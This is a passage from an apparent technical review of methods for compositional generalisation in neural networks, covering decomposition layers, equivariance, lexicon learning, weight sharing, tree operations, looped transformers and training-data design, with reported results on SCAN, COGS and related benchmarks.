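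The gain for FWM also depended on the number of rounds. In a smaller comparison over three runs, with the number of input parts held fixed, the error on swapped names was 0.83% with three rounds, 3.28% with two and 3.32% with four. With two or four rounds, FWM did worse than it did without AID.

Park and colleagues also added AID to a linear transformer, where it produces the keys and values. They tested this on Sort-of-CLEVR, in which a network answers questions about one, two or three objects in a picture of six coloured shapes. The table shows accuracy for two versions of the transformer that have the same total size but divide their attention differently.

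| Linear transformer | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads of 64 dimensions | 69.3% | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| The same, with AID | 98.9% | 78.6% | 63.7% |
| 8 heads of 32 dimensions | 82.5% | 78.3% | 60.0% |
| The same, with AID | 98.9% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

AID almost solved the questions about a single object, but questions about relations remained difficult. With eight heads, the gain on three-object questions shrank from 7.3 points to 1.0, and the gain on two-object questions disappeared. Better decomposition apparently helps a network identify an object's properties much more than it helps with comparing objects. Park and colleagues also do not mention holding out any combinations of shape and colour from training, so these scores are weaker evidence about systematic generalisation than the bAbI results.

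AID made almost no difference on ordinary text. On a large set of Wikipedia articles, it lowered a linear transformer's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, from 37.53 to 37.15. Enlarging the feed-forward layers in the same places instead lowered perplexity to 37.31, more than half of that gain.

### Discrete dictionaries

Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning*, found that neither FWM nor FWM with AID could reliably recall the new pairs in the hardest version of associative recall, where no training word linked the two groups. They suspected that AID has no explicit way to map a new input onto features it has already learned.

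The D3 layer gives each component a dictionary of learned key-value pairs. The network turns the input into a query, finds the few keys that match it best and takes a weighted average of their values. It then adds a transformed copy of the query, so the result is not completely discrete. A role and its unbinding vector share one dictionary. If "Julie" selects the same entries when the network stores a fact and when it reads a question, the two vectors are likely to match.

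With D3, FWM reached nearly 100% on the hardest version of associative recall, even though the two groups of training pairs are unconnected. Schug and colleagues found that a learner in this situation can fit all the training data with mismatched modules. But the task makes decomposition easy, because each input joins the vector for the first word to the vector for the second, and the network only has to keep them apart. FWM fails without D3 even here, which shows how easily a standard network mixes the two.

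The results on the other tests were less uniform:

- **Systematic bAbI.** With swapped names, D3 reduced TPR-RNN's error to 3.50%, better than AID's 5.61%. For FWM the best D3 version reached 1.96%, behind AID's 1.21%, though it added only about 20,000 parameters where AID added 500,000.
- **Sort-of-CLEVR.** At about the same size as the AID version, D3 matched it on three-object questions (63.1% against 63.7%). A larger dictionary raised this to 68.8%.
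- **Wikipedia text.** The best version had a perplexity of 37.01. One of the smaller versions, at 37.62, was slightly worse than the transformer without D3.

Some of this variation depends on whether the fillers also come from a dictionary. Using a dictionary for fillers improved results on the bAbI and picture questions, which have about 200 possible answers, but worsened them on associative recall and Wikipedia text, which have 500 or more. This may be because a limited set of dictionary entries suits roles, which are few, better than fillers, which can be almost anything. Park and colleagues say they do not fully understand when each version works better.

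### Soft TPR and the question of scale

A network trained on images may struggle to produce vectors that are exact sums of tensor products, or TPRs. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) uses an autoencoder that produces a "Soft TPR", a vector that only needs to be close to a TPR. A decoder then converts this vector into an explicit TPR. On a standard measure of how cleanly a representation separates the properties of an image, the method scored 29% higher than earlier methods on pictures of cars and 74% higher on a harder set of pictures. It added fewer than 14,000 parameters, and enlarging the competing models did not improve their scores.

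These scores measure the form of the code, and Montero and colleagues' experiments suggest that a cleaner code is not by itself evidence of better recombination.

More recent work has concentrated on the theory and on analysing existing networks. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026), for example, studies tensor memories for nested structures, in which each additional role multiplies the size of the memory. The memory is already large with two keys. With the vector sizes that Park, Choi and Lee used for TPR-RNN on systematic bAbI (90 numbers for an entity and 20 for a relation), it holds 90 × 20 × 90 = 162,000 numbers for each story. D3 has its own scaling problem, because every new component needs another dictionary.

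The TP-Transformer in the arithmetic comparison had about 49 million parameters, and the language models with AID and D3 had about 44 million. Large language models have billions. At that scale, there seems to be no published case of a network with explicit roles and fillers handling new combinations better than an ordinary transformer.

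## Sharing weights across symbols, positions and steps

Tensor product retrieval works for every filler because the network applies the same multiplication to each one. Weight sharing gives the learned parts of a network a similar property. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so an edge detector learned on the left side also works on the right. Most networks trained on SCAN and COGS share far less. Each word has its own embedding, each position in a transformer's input usually has its own vector, and each layer has its own weights. What such a network learns about "run", about position 5 or in layer 2 may therefore not carry over to "jump", position 30 or layer 4.

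### Interchangeable words

A network f is equivariant to a renaming g if

f(gx) = g f(x)

In other words, renaming the input symbols renames the output in the same way and changes nothing else. Let g swap "run" with "jump" in commands and RUN with JUMP in action sequences. If the network answers RUN RUN to "run twice", the equation leaves only one possible answer to "jump twice":

f(jump twice) = f(g(run twice)) = g f(run twice) = g(RUN RUN) = JUMP JUMP

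Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* that compositionality in language is a form of equivariance. They built networks that are equivariant whatever weights they learn.

A toy version shows how this is possible. Represent each word by two numbers, with "run" as (1, 0) and "jump" as (0, 1). A word that g leaves alone, such as "twice", has the same number in both places. An ordinary layer from two numbers to two numbers has four free weights. The equivariant layer has only two, a and b:

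new first = a × first + b × second
new second = b × first + a × second

With a = 2 and b = −1, "run" becomes (2, −1) and "jump" becomes (−1, 2), the same pair reversed. This holds for any a and b. If the output layer follows the same pattern, training on "run" also sets the weights for "jump". Gordon and colleagues replaced the two numbers with vectors and built the constraint into the embeddings, the recurrent layers, the attention and the output.

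Their network scored 99.1% on the "jump" split of SCAN and 92.0% on "around right", where the better of the two-stream networks had reached 83.2%. It scored 15.9% on the length split. Renaming the words of a command never makes its output longer, so the equation doesn't help with commands that need more actions than any in training.

The method gives the network part of the grammar, because a designer has to specify the symmetry beforehand. For the "jump" split, the designer has to list the four interchangeable verbs and match each to its action, because the equation holds for SCAN only if g renames the verb and its action together. For "around right", the interchangeable words are "left" and "right".

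The number of renamings is another constraint, since four verbs can trade places in 24 ways and eight verbs in 40,320. Gordon and colleagues used only cyclic shifts, in which each verb takes the place of the next one in a list, so there are only as many renamings as verbs. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) extended their network to eight verbs in this way, and notes that a later meta-learning method by Lake and Baroni also encodes verb equivariance, through altered training examples. Other methods make a pretrained model equivariant by using every renaming in the set. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) says this is why they had been restricted to small sets, and its more efficient design handled a set of eight on new versions of SCAN.

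A single renaming also changes every verb in a command at once. The four shifts produce four commands from "run twice and walk left". *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) combines equivariance with the division into alignment and translation that Russin and colleagues proposed. Its alignment stays the same under any renaming, so each word can change independently. The same command covers 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of verbs, and this count grows exponentially with the number of words.

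### A lexicon shared by all contexts

Akyürek and Andreas (2021), in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, started from the copy mechanism, which lets a network output a word directly from its input. Copying is useless when the two vocabularies differ, as "jump" and JUMP do. They therefore added a table L, in which L(v, w) is the probability that input word v translates to output symbol w. The table takes no account of the rest of the sentence, so the network uses the same entry for "jump" in every context. The probability of output symbol w at step i is

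p(yᵢ = w) = p_gate · p_write(w) + (1 − p_gate) · Σⱼ αᵢⱼ L(xⱼ, w)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention on input word j, p_write is the ordinary prediction, and p_gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that divides the weight between the two routes. Suppose the ordinary route gives JUMP a probability of only 0.05, because training never showed JUMP in a long sequence. With 0.9 of the attention on "jump", a correct table and a gate of 0.2, JUMP still gets 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.73. If L maps every word to itself, the formula is the plain copy mechanism.

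Akyürek and Andreas filled in the table of word pairs before training the network and compared several ways of doing so. Their own rule pairs v with w only if w appears in the output exactly when v appears in the input, though it makes some allowance for words that share one meaning, such as "bless" and "blessed". The results table gives average accuracy for an LSTM with attention.

| Source of the lexicon | "Jump" | "Around right" | COGS |
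|---|---|---|---|
| No lexicon | 0% | 9% | 51% |
| Strict rule | 92% | 95% | 82% |
| Co-occurrence statistics | 95% | 2% | 82% |
| Statistical word alignment | 79% | 0% | 82% |
| Bayesian model of word learning | 82% | 2% | 70% |

The three statistical methods fail on "around right" because "around" occurs only with "left" in that training set, so they link "around" to the left turn. This one wrong entry is enough to cancel the benefit. The strict rule avoids the error because the left turn also occurs without "around".

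When Akyürek and Andreas started with a uniform lexicon table and learned its entries during training, accuracy on COGS was 56%, only 5 points higher than with no lexicon. A network can fit the COGS training set perfectly without a good lexicon, so training does little to produce one. Adjusting an already good lexicon during training raised accuracy only from 82% to 83%.

The lexicon mostly helped with verbs, while plain copying, which scored 66%, already handled most nouns in new roles. On a translation task with 19,222 English–Chinese training pairs, statistical word alignment produced the best lexicon. It raised a standard score for translation quality from 24.2 to 25.5, and from 17.5 to 19.6 on sentences with an English word that occurred only once in training. In a miniature language with 14 training examples, the network scored 79%, close to the 81% that people scored, and made most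 of its errors on sequences longer than those in training.

### Relative positions and reused layers

Transformers need information about word order, because attention alone treats its input as an unordered set. The original method adds a vector for each absolute position to the word's embedding. A network trained on sequences of up to 22 symbols has then had no practice with the vector for position 30. Relative position encodings depend on distance. In simplified form, the attention score from position i to position j is

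qᵢ · kⱼ + qᵢ · rᵢ₋ⱼ

where qᵢ is the query, kⱼ the key and rᵢ₋ⱼ a vector for the distance between them. "Attend to the previous symbol" is then the same operation at position 3 and position 300.

The Universal Transformer applies the same idea to depth by using one set of weights for every layer. Suppose a task requires two operations in sequence, and in every training example A comes first and B second. In an ordinary transformer, layer 1 may learn only A and layer 2 only B, so the network cannot apply B before A. A shared layer learns both and can apply either at any step.

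In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) tested both forms of sharing and also changed ordinary training settings that earlier studies had copied from machine translation. The table gives average accuracy, with results from other papers in the "earlier" column.

| Test | Earlier | Standard transformer | Shared layers | Relative positions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
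| SCAN, trained on up to 26 actions | 0% | 30% | 21% | 72% | 100% |
| CFQ, longer outputs | 66% | 57% | 77% | 64% | 81% |
| CFQ, average of three MCD splits | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| PCFG SET, productivity | 50% | 65% | 78% | – | 85% |
| PCFG SET, systematicity | 72% | 87% | 93% | 89% | 96% |
| COGS | 35% | 80% | 78% | 81% | 77% |

The dash marks a network that was too unstable to train. Sharing helped most on length and on the string-editing language of PCFG SET. It made no difference on CFQ's MCD splits and slightly reduced accuracy on COGS, perhaps because reusing one set of weights leaves a network less capacity.

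The SCAN result depends on the length limit for training outputs. Csordás and colleagues attribute much of the earlier failure to absolute positions, which lead a network to learn to end its output at the positions where training outputs ended. But with the original limit of 22 actions, the network with both forms of sharing had a median accuracy of 20%. That limit also removes some combinations of words from training entirely, and examples with these combinations make up 80% of the test. Relative positions remove the difficulty with length but not with unseen combinations.

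### Earlier baselines were too weak

The standard transformer in the table scored 80% on COGS, compared with 35% for Kim and Linzen's, without any new architecture. The largest single cause of the gap was early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on ordinary validation data stops improving. Those data resemble the training set, so every reasonable network soon scores about 100% on them, long before its accuracy on new combinations has levelled off. When Csordás and colleagues disabled early stopping in Kim and Linzen's own code, accuracy rose to 65%. The original setup was also very unstable. Changing its random seed from 1 to 2 produced a network that scored 2.5%.

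They then changed the relative size of word and position vectors. On COGS, the usual scheme of enlarging the word vectors gave 78% accuracy, no scaling gave 62%, and shrinking the position vectors gave 80%. On the PCFG SET productivity test, the same three schemes gave 47%, 63% and 65%. Most of the standard transformer's gain on PCFG SET came from training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25.

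The measured gain from a specialised method depends on the baseline. Akyürek and Andreas's lexicon raised an LSTM's accuracy on COGS by 31 points, but its best score of 83% is only 2 points above that of the best plain transformer of Csordás and colleagues. Specialised methods can also score lower when rerun. Akyürek and Andreas measured an average of 57% for Russin and colleagues' Syntactic Attention on the "jump" split, against the 78.4% originally reported, and attributed the difference to the original average excluding runs that scored zero.

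Better settings did not close every gap. Scores on the MCD splits hardly changed. Three of the 21 COGS cases are structural, so a network that fails all three can still score 86% overall. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that a transformer scored about 2% on a structural COGS task without more varied training data.

The improved scores may also be slightly too high. COGS, SCAN and PCFG SET have no validation set of new combinations, so Csordás and colleagues had to examine accuracy on the test set. They recommend that future benchmarks include such a validation set. They also recommend that researchers select networks by accuracy rather than loss, because on COGS and CFQ the average loss on new combinations grew during training even while accuracy rose. The loss on wrong answers increased more than the loss on right answers fell.

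### The Neural Data Router

A shared layer makes every operation available at every step, but the network must also apply each operation at the right time and to the right inputs. To evaluate ((4 × 7) + 2), it has to leave the 2 unchanged while it multiplies 4 by 7. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) added two mechanisms for this to a transformer with shared layers.

The copy gate lets a position skip a step. At each step, position i has a state h. The network computes a summary a from attention over all positions, a proposed new state u from a, and a gate g, also from a. The new state is

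h′ = g ⊙ u + (1 − g) ⊙ h

The gate's values lie between 0 and 1, and when g is 0 the position keeps its old state. Because a depends on the other positions, the position holding the 2 in the example can keep its state until the product next to it has been computed. Csordás and colleagues set the gate's starting bias to −3, which makes g about 0.05, so an untrained network mostly copies each position's old state.

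Geometric attention favours the nearest match. The network first computes Pᵢⱼ, the probability, judged separately for each position, that position j is what position i needs. The attention weight is then

Aᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ × Πₖ (1 − Pᵢₖ)

where the product runs over all positions k closer to i than j is. If two positions both match with probability 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whereas softmax would weight them equally. Another learned term lets each position look only left or only right. It encodes direction without distance, so it contains nothing that could overfit to the lengths seen in training.

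Csordás and colleagues tested the network on three tasks:

- **Table lookup.** The input is one of eight symbols and a list of functions to apply in turn, such as "101 d a b". Training used up to 5 functions and the test 9 or 10. In the backward version, the functions come first and in reverse order.
- **Arithmetic.** The network evaluates nested sums and products and gives the last digit. Training covered nesting depths of up to 5 and the test depths of 7 and 8.
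- **ListOps.** The network evaluates nested operations on lists, such as the maximum or the median, with the same depths.

All three tasks had a validation set of intermediate length or depth, so the tests did not have to guide development.

| Model | Lookup, forward | Lookup, backward | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 22% | 74% | 71% |
| LSTM, both directions | 100% | 100% | 82% | 57% |
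| Transformer, shared layers | 13% | 12% | 47% | 74% |
| The same, relative positions | 23% | 13% | 77% | 79% |
| Neural Data Router | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

On table lookup, the transformer without the new mechanisms did no better than guessing among the eight symbols, despite its shared layers. Geometric attention without the gate scored 16% forward and 15% backward. The gate with relative positions scored 99% forward but only 19% backward. Relative positions thus help only where the relevant distance stays constant. In the backward version it changes with the input's length, because the network gives its answer at the last position and the function it needs is at the start.

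The LSTM results show that a network can also succeed when its reading direction happens to match the order of computation. Nested expressions have no such direction, because the deepest operation may be in the middle. On a lookup problem, the gates in the Neural Data Router opened one after another as each result became available. On ListOps, the network carried out independent operations in parallel, so the number of steps it needed depended on the expression's depth, not its length.

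The network needs at least as many steps as the longest chain of dependent operations, and the experimenter fixes the number of steps beforehand. It is an encoder that gives a single answer. Csordás and colleagues left tasks that require an output sequence, such as SCAN and COGS, to future work.

### Fixed operations on trees

The Neural Data Router still has to learn each operation from examples, whereas the Differentiable Tree Machine has its operations built in and learns only when and where to apply them. Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, store a binary tree as a tensor product representation, with each position in the tree as a role and the word there as its filler. The machine has three operations from the programming language Lisp: car extracts the left subtree, cdr extracts the right subtree, and cons joins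 two trees under a new root.

Each operation is a fixed linear transformation of the roles. Let r₀ₓ be the role vector for the position reached by going left and then along path x. The matrix for car is

D₀ = Σₓ rₓ r₀ₓᵀ

Because the role vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, D₀ turns each r₀ₓ into rₓ, which moves everything in the left subtree up one level and deletes the rest. D₀ does not depend on the fillers, so the same matrix works for any words and, up to a preset maximum depth, for trees of any shape.

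Suppose the source tree has "Ann" on the left and a subtree (sees, Bill) on the right, and the target is a logical form with the verb first, (sees, (Ann, Bill)). One program that produces it is:

1. Apply car to the source, which gives "Ann".
2. Apply cdr to the source, which gives (sees, Bill).
3. Apply car to the result of step 2, which gives "sees".
4. Apply cdr to the result of step 2, which gives "Bill".
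5. Apply cons to "Ann" and "Bill".
6. Apply cons to "sees" and the result of step 5.

At each step, a transformer layer chooses an operation, which earlier trees to use as inputs, and the word to place at a new root. The machine stores the resulting tree in memory, and the last tree is the output. Each step computes a weighted mixture of all three operations, applied to mixtures of the stored trees, so that gradient descent can train the choices. During training the weights settled on nearly pure choices, so the finished network can be read as a program. The early mixtures were necessary, since accuracy fell below 10% when Soulos and colleagues forced discrete choices during training.

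The machine was tested on four tasks, each with 10,000 training examples. Three of them convert between English sentences and logical forms. The lexical test used adjectives that never occurred in training, and the structural test used longer strings of adjectives and new tree positions. On the three language tasks, the machine scored 100% on both tests, while transformers, LSTMs and two kinds of tree network scored 0% on the lexical test and at most 19% on the structural test. On the fourth task, following coded sequences of car and cdr, the machine scored 94% on the lexical test and 93% on the structural test, and the others scored between 47% and 74%.

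The comparison on new words is somewhat unfair to the other networks, since none had a copy mechanism and an ordinary decoder has never produced those words. The result on new structures is more informative. In an ablation where the network had to learn the matrices for the three operations, it still scored 99% on new words, but its accuracy on new structures fell from 100% to 35%. To generalise to new structures, the network needed operations that treat every tree alike as well as explicit tree representations.

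The machine's input and output must both be trees, with the same vocabulary. The number of possible positions roughly doubles with each level of depth, so a tree of depth 10 needs 2,047 role vectors. *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024) notes that the machine runs for a preset 12 to 28 steps, with a different transformer layer for each. It uses the same tree operations at every step but chooses among them with different weights.

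Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) removed some of these limits in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*. Their version stores only the occupied positions, each with a binary number as its address, so it can extract a subtree by selecting some addresses and shifting their digits. This and a more compact way of summarising trees for the transformer cut the parameters from 72 million to 1 million. In one program-translation task, the training data used only x and y as variable names. When the test replaced x with z, the new version scored 61%, against 3% for two transformers.

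It also accepts word sequences, by treating each word as a tree with one node and building larger trees with cons. The table gives the best of five runs on SCAN, which makes the results look better than an average would.

| Test | Transformer | Sparse tree machine, parsed outputs | Sparse tree machine, unparsed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word seen in one training example | 8% | 99% | 87% |
| Longer action sequences | 7% | 75% | 6% |
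| MCD splits | 2% | 3% | 0% |

The gain on length appeared only when a hand-written parser had turned the training outputs into trees. On GeoQuery, a set of real geography questions with about 500 training examples, the tree machine scored 73% on ordinary test questions and the transformer 88%. On new question templates, the tree machine scored 20% and the transformer 79%. Built-in tree operations seem to help little if the network cannot first work out which trees the words form.

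### Looped transformers in 2026

Recent work has returned to reusing layers, now mostly under the name of looped transformers. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) defines them by the update

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ)

where hᵣ is the network's state after r loops and F is a block of one or more layers. A block of 3 layers applied 10 times computes through 30 layers but stores the weights of 3. Some versions relax the sharing and give each loop small corrections of its own.

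*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reproduces the Neural Data Router's gain on deeper problems and, on some tasks, extends it. It reports that tiny networks with shared layers, trained on problems of depth 1 and 2, scored 100% at every depth from 3 to 30. One of the three tasks was a version of ListOps with at most three arguments per operation.

On other tasks, sharing weights across steps helps only up to a point. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares a single looped layer with an ordinary seven-layer transformer that uses about the same amount of computation on the training lengths. Both scored 100% on problems of those lengths. On longer problems, with 11 to 19 swaps, the looped network scored 90.6% and the ordinary one 28.1%. On 20 to 40 swaps the scores were 4.6% and 0.0%, and on 40 to 80 swaps the looped network had no advantage. *Loop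 the Loopies!* (2026) describes the same pattern across several studies, in which repeating the same update stops helping far beyond the depth it was trained for.

Results depend heavily on the number of loops. In the swap experiment, the looped network was given a number of loops matched to each problem's length, which is a hint about how much work the problem needs. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports that a Universal Transformer that learned when to stop hardly increased its number of loops on harder problems. When judging whether one point in a graph can be reached from another, it fell to chance once the path had 8 or more links. The paper's own network takes the number of loops as a setting and has a gate that initially favours leaving the state unchanged, much like the copy gate. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) also separates the number of loops from the number of steps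 in the task, because one loop updates every position at once and need not correspond to one step.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that shared layers solve systematic composition problems on which ordinary transformers struggle, and that extra loops at test time let a network combine longer chains of facts. It also reviews earlier work at larger scale, in which looped models pretrained on 250 billion tokens of text had a stronger bias towards reasoning than ordinary transformers of the same effective depth, but memorised less and were worse at predicting the next word.

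## Training data, their order and the training objective

Researchers can keep a standard network and change its training examples, their order or the objective, instead of changing the network with two-stream designs, slots, tensor products or shared weights. Lake and Baroni's networks scored 88% on "jump" after training on 32 longer "jump" commands, but those commands used the word in the same kind of context as the test. A stricter experiment leaves the tested combination out of training and changes only the other examples.

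### Type diversity

Transformers do far worse on the structural cases of COGS than on the lexical ones. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) attribute this gap to the training data, whereas many researchers had concluded that the architecture handles structure badly. Type diversity is the number of different rules that build phrases of a given type. For example, one rule builds both "a cat" and "the mice" from an article and a noun, while another builds "a cat on a mat". COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase, so a network gets plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable and very little that noun phrases are.

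To test this, they used the COGS case in which phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. They added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, but never this kind as a subject. Each row of the table also includes the additions from the rows above it, and the figures are averages over 12 runs.

| Training data | Accuracy on the withheld case |
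|---|---|
| Original kinds of noun phrase | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects only | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The amount of data does not explain the rise, because the first row already includes 60% more examples than COGS. The extra examples were made by swapping words in existing sentences. The new tenses add no noun phrases, and their effect was less than half the standard deviation between runs.

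*ReCOGS* had offered another explanation. In COGS, the first variable in the logical form never belongs to a noun with a prepositional phrase, and a network can learn this accident as if it were a rule. Adding phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" broke the pattern and raised accuracy from 0% to about 25%. Moisio and colleagues got 32.0% when they repeated the experiment, but only 0.2% when they added these phrases to subjects alone, which should have been enough to break the pattern. The network apparently also needed to be trained on the new phrases in the same position as the prepositional ones, as evidence that the two kinds are interchangeable. The rise to 6.2% in the table suggests that surface details still have a small effect.

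They then made 120 versions of SCAN, adding up to 90 invented verbs, 90 invented verb phrases and 16 invented ways of ordering three phrases, while keeping the training set about the same size. Each version withheld most uses of one verb, one verb phrase and one ordering. Accuracy was 0–3% when a type had little diversity and 60–90% when it had a lot, with much the same pattern for single words and for structures. More diversity in one type could lower accuracy on another. With 90 invented verbs in training, adding 90 invented verb phrases reduced accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, probably because each construction then had fewer examples.

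This is good evidence against blaming the architecture for these particular failures, since only the data changed. It doesn't extend to deeper nesting, because Moisio and colleagues left out the two other structural cases in COGS, which require variable names that never occur in training. On SLOG, a variant of COGS with more structural cases, their changes raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%, and part of that gain came from a different output format. Accuracy on one kind of nested clause rose from near 0% to about 80%, but accuracy on relative clauses in subjects reached only 1.8%.

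In Moisio and colleagues' experiments, each invented construction increased the compound divergence between training and test, and accuracy rose with it (correlations of 0.89 to 0.96). Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises, but they raised divergence by making the test less like the training data, whereas Moisio and colleagues added training material that the test never used. Compound divergence does not distinguish these situations, so it is a poor general measure of how hard a test is.

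### More colours, better recognition of shapes

Varying a property that the network does not have to predict can also help. Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, trained a transformer to fill gaps in written descriptions of pictures, each showing 3 to 10 objects. In training, cubes and cylinders each appeared in only some of the colours, and the test showed them in the others. With 8 colours, the network identified the shape far less often than the 33% expected from guessing, because it had learned to infer shape from colour, which gave the wrong answer on every withheld pair.

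Raising the number of colours from 8 to 216 improved accuracy on the withheld pairs by up to 89 percentage points, while adding more examples with 8 colours slightly reduced it. Training on a quarter of the 216-colour set gave much better results than training on the whole 8-colour set. Del Río and colleagues suggest that having many colours makes every pairing harder to memorise, so the network learns to recognise shape separately.

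Two other changes had smaller effects. Allowing only three colours in each picture raised shape accuracy by up to 14.8 points but reduced colour accuracy by up to 14.3. Randomly shifting the hue of the whole picture raised shape accuracy by up to 15 points without reducing colour accuracy.

The statistical dependence between colour and shape in the training set partly explains these results. Normalised mutual information measures how much knowing one property helps predict another, and is 0 when the two are independent. Accuracy on withheld pairs was higher when the mutual information between colour and shape was lower (correlation −0.79). But among training sets with similar mutual information, those with more colours still gave better results.

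### The coverage principle

These studies show that variety helps, but not how much of it a network needs. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give a precise condition, which they call coverage. Some questions need two steps, such as "Where was Ann's mother born?" Suppose Ann's mother and Ben's boss are both Carol, but the training data contain only questions and final answers, so Carol is never mentioned. If the data give the same birthplace for "Ann's mother" and "Ben's boss", a learner has some evidence that the two phrases are interchangeable. If the data also give the employer of Ann's mother, the learner can infer the employer of Ben's boss.

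The formal definition has three steps:

1. Two fragments are equivalent at strength k if the training data contain at least k contexts in which both occur, and the answers agree in every such context.
2. Two inputs are linked if they differ only by a pair of equivalent fragments.
3. The k-coverage of a training set contains its own examples and every input that a chain of links connects to one of them.

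Coverage depends only on the data, so researchers can compute it before training any network. Like Schug and colleagues' connected support, it requires training examples that link the parts together.

Chang and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2-style transformers trained from scratch. Each task chained two or more lookup tables filled at random, so a network could not exploit any other regularity. With 50 symbols and 5,000 training examples, every test item that used familiar table entries was covered at k = 1, but one shared context was not enough in practice. With 10,000 training examples, test items with more shared contexts reached high accuracy much sooner, while those with few improved slowly even after long training. Items outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 2%.

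They also proved how much data a learner of this kind needs. For a vocabulary of n symbols, the number of training examples must grow roughly as

N ∝ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

For k = 2 the predicted exponent is 2.25, and the measured exponent was 2.26. Doubling the vocabulary therefore requires almost five times as much data. The exponent barely changed when the network grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the exponent for a different architecture, Mamba, was also within the predicted range. For three-step tasks the measured exponent was 2.58, but it fell to 1.76 when Chang and colleagues trained the networks to write out the intermediate results.

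Even this works poorly on some tasks. In one, the second symbol affects both the first step and the second, so two fragments with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also share that symbol. The networks did poorly on this task even when training included about 50,000 of the 61,000 possible combinations. After extremely long training, one reached 96% accuracy, but it had formed a separate internal representation of each intermediate result for each value of the second symbol. Writing out the intermediate result helped only partly.

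If a learner relies only on interchangeable fragments, the coverage of its training data limits how far it can generalise. Chang and colleagues deliberately removed other kinds of regularity, which natural tasks often have. For example, if both steps of a task use the same table, a network with shared layers could apply in the second step what it learned in the first.

Coverage also depends on what counts as the same context. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) measures it for all 21 COGS cases. The seven cases in which a word moves to a new argument position have zero coverage under one way of grouping contexts and almost complete coverage under another. A very coarse grouping covers 76% of the test overall, but the paper treats it as a control that merges too many contexts, so high coverage alone does not justify a grouping.

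### Recombining the training examples

If the training data show which fragments are interchangeable, a program can make the missing combinations and add them to the training set. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) introduced a simple method for this, called GECA. If two fragments occur in the same context at least once, GECA treats them as interchangeable everywhere. A fragment can have gaps, so it can include both a word in the command and the matching action in the output.

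In SCAN, "walk" and "jump" both occur as complete commands, paired with WALK and JUMP. GECA uses this as evidence that the pairs can replace each other. It then uses a longer example, "walk left twice" (LTURN WALK LTURN WALK), to produce "jump left twice" (LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP). Andreas trained the same recurrent network with and without the new examples, and the table gives exact-match accuracy. GeoQuery and SCHOLAR are sets of questions that the network translates into database queries.

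| Test | Original data | With GECA |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0% | 87% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 0% | 82% |
| GeoQuery, new questions | 68% | 68% |
| GeoQuery, new queries | 39% | 49% |
| SCHOLAR, new questions | 57% | 56% |
| SCHOLAR, new queries | 3% | 3% |

For the "jump" split, GECA added only 395 examples to 12,620. The added examples included just 5% of the test commands, so most of the gain came from generalisation beyond them. The evidence for these examples came from only three bare commands, "run", "walk" and "look", without which GECA could not have produced any new uses of "jump".

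GECA's rule is linguistically wrong, as Andreas admits. English words such as "record" are both nouns and verbs, so GECA can treat many nouns and verbs as interchangeable. It also created a question about a river named Florida. Most errors of this kind do little harm, and 98 of 100 synthetic GeoQuery examples that Andreas checked had the correct meaning. The method fails when there is little to recombine. SCHOLAR queries rarely reuse parts of other queries, and GECA produced none of the test items for new queries.

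GECA did poorly on harder tests. *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (2021) reports that it scored 22.8–24.9% on SCAN's MCD split and was too slow to run on COGS. Ruis and colleagues found that GECA made performance worse on gSCAN. It added scenes with a red square as the target but no commands that mentioned one, and it removed all references to red circles. *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) notes that this comparison used a recurrent network, and transformers have since done better on several of the splits.

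### Parts before combinations

A curriculum is the order in which training examples are presented, and a natural one teaches single rules before their combinations. Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, used tasks that each combined three rules. A sensory rule picks out a feature such as "red", a logical rule sets a condition such as "both", and a motor rule specifies which finger to press. Four rules of each kind give 64 tasks. People who had practised four of these tasks scored 84% on the others, compared with 88% on the practised ones.

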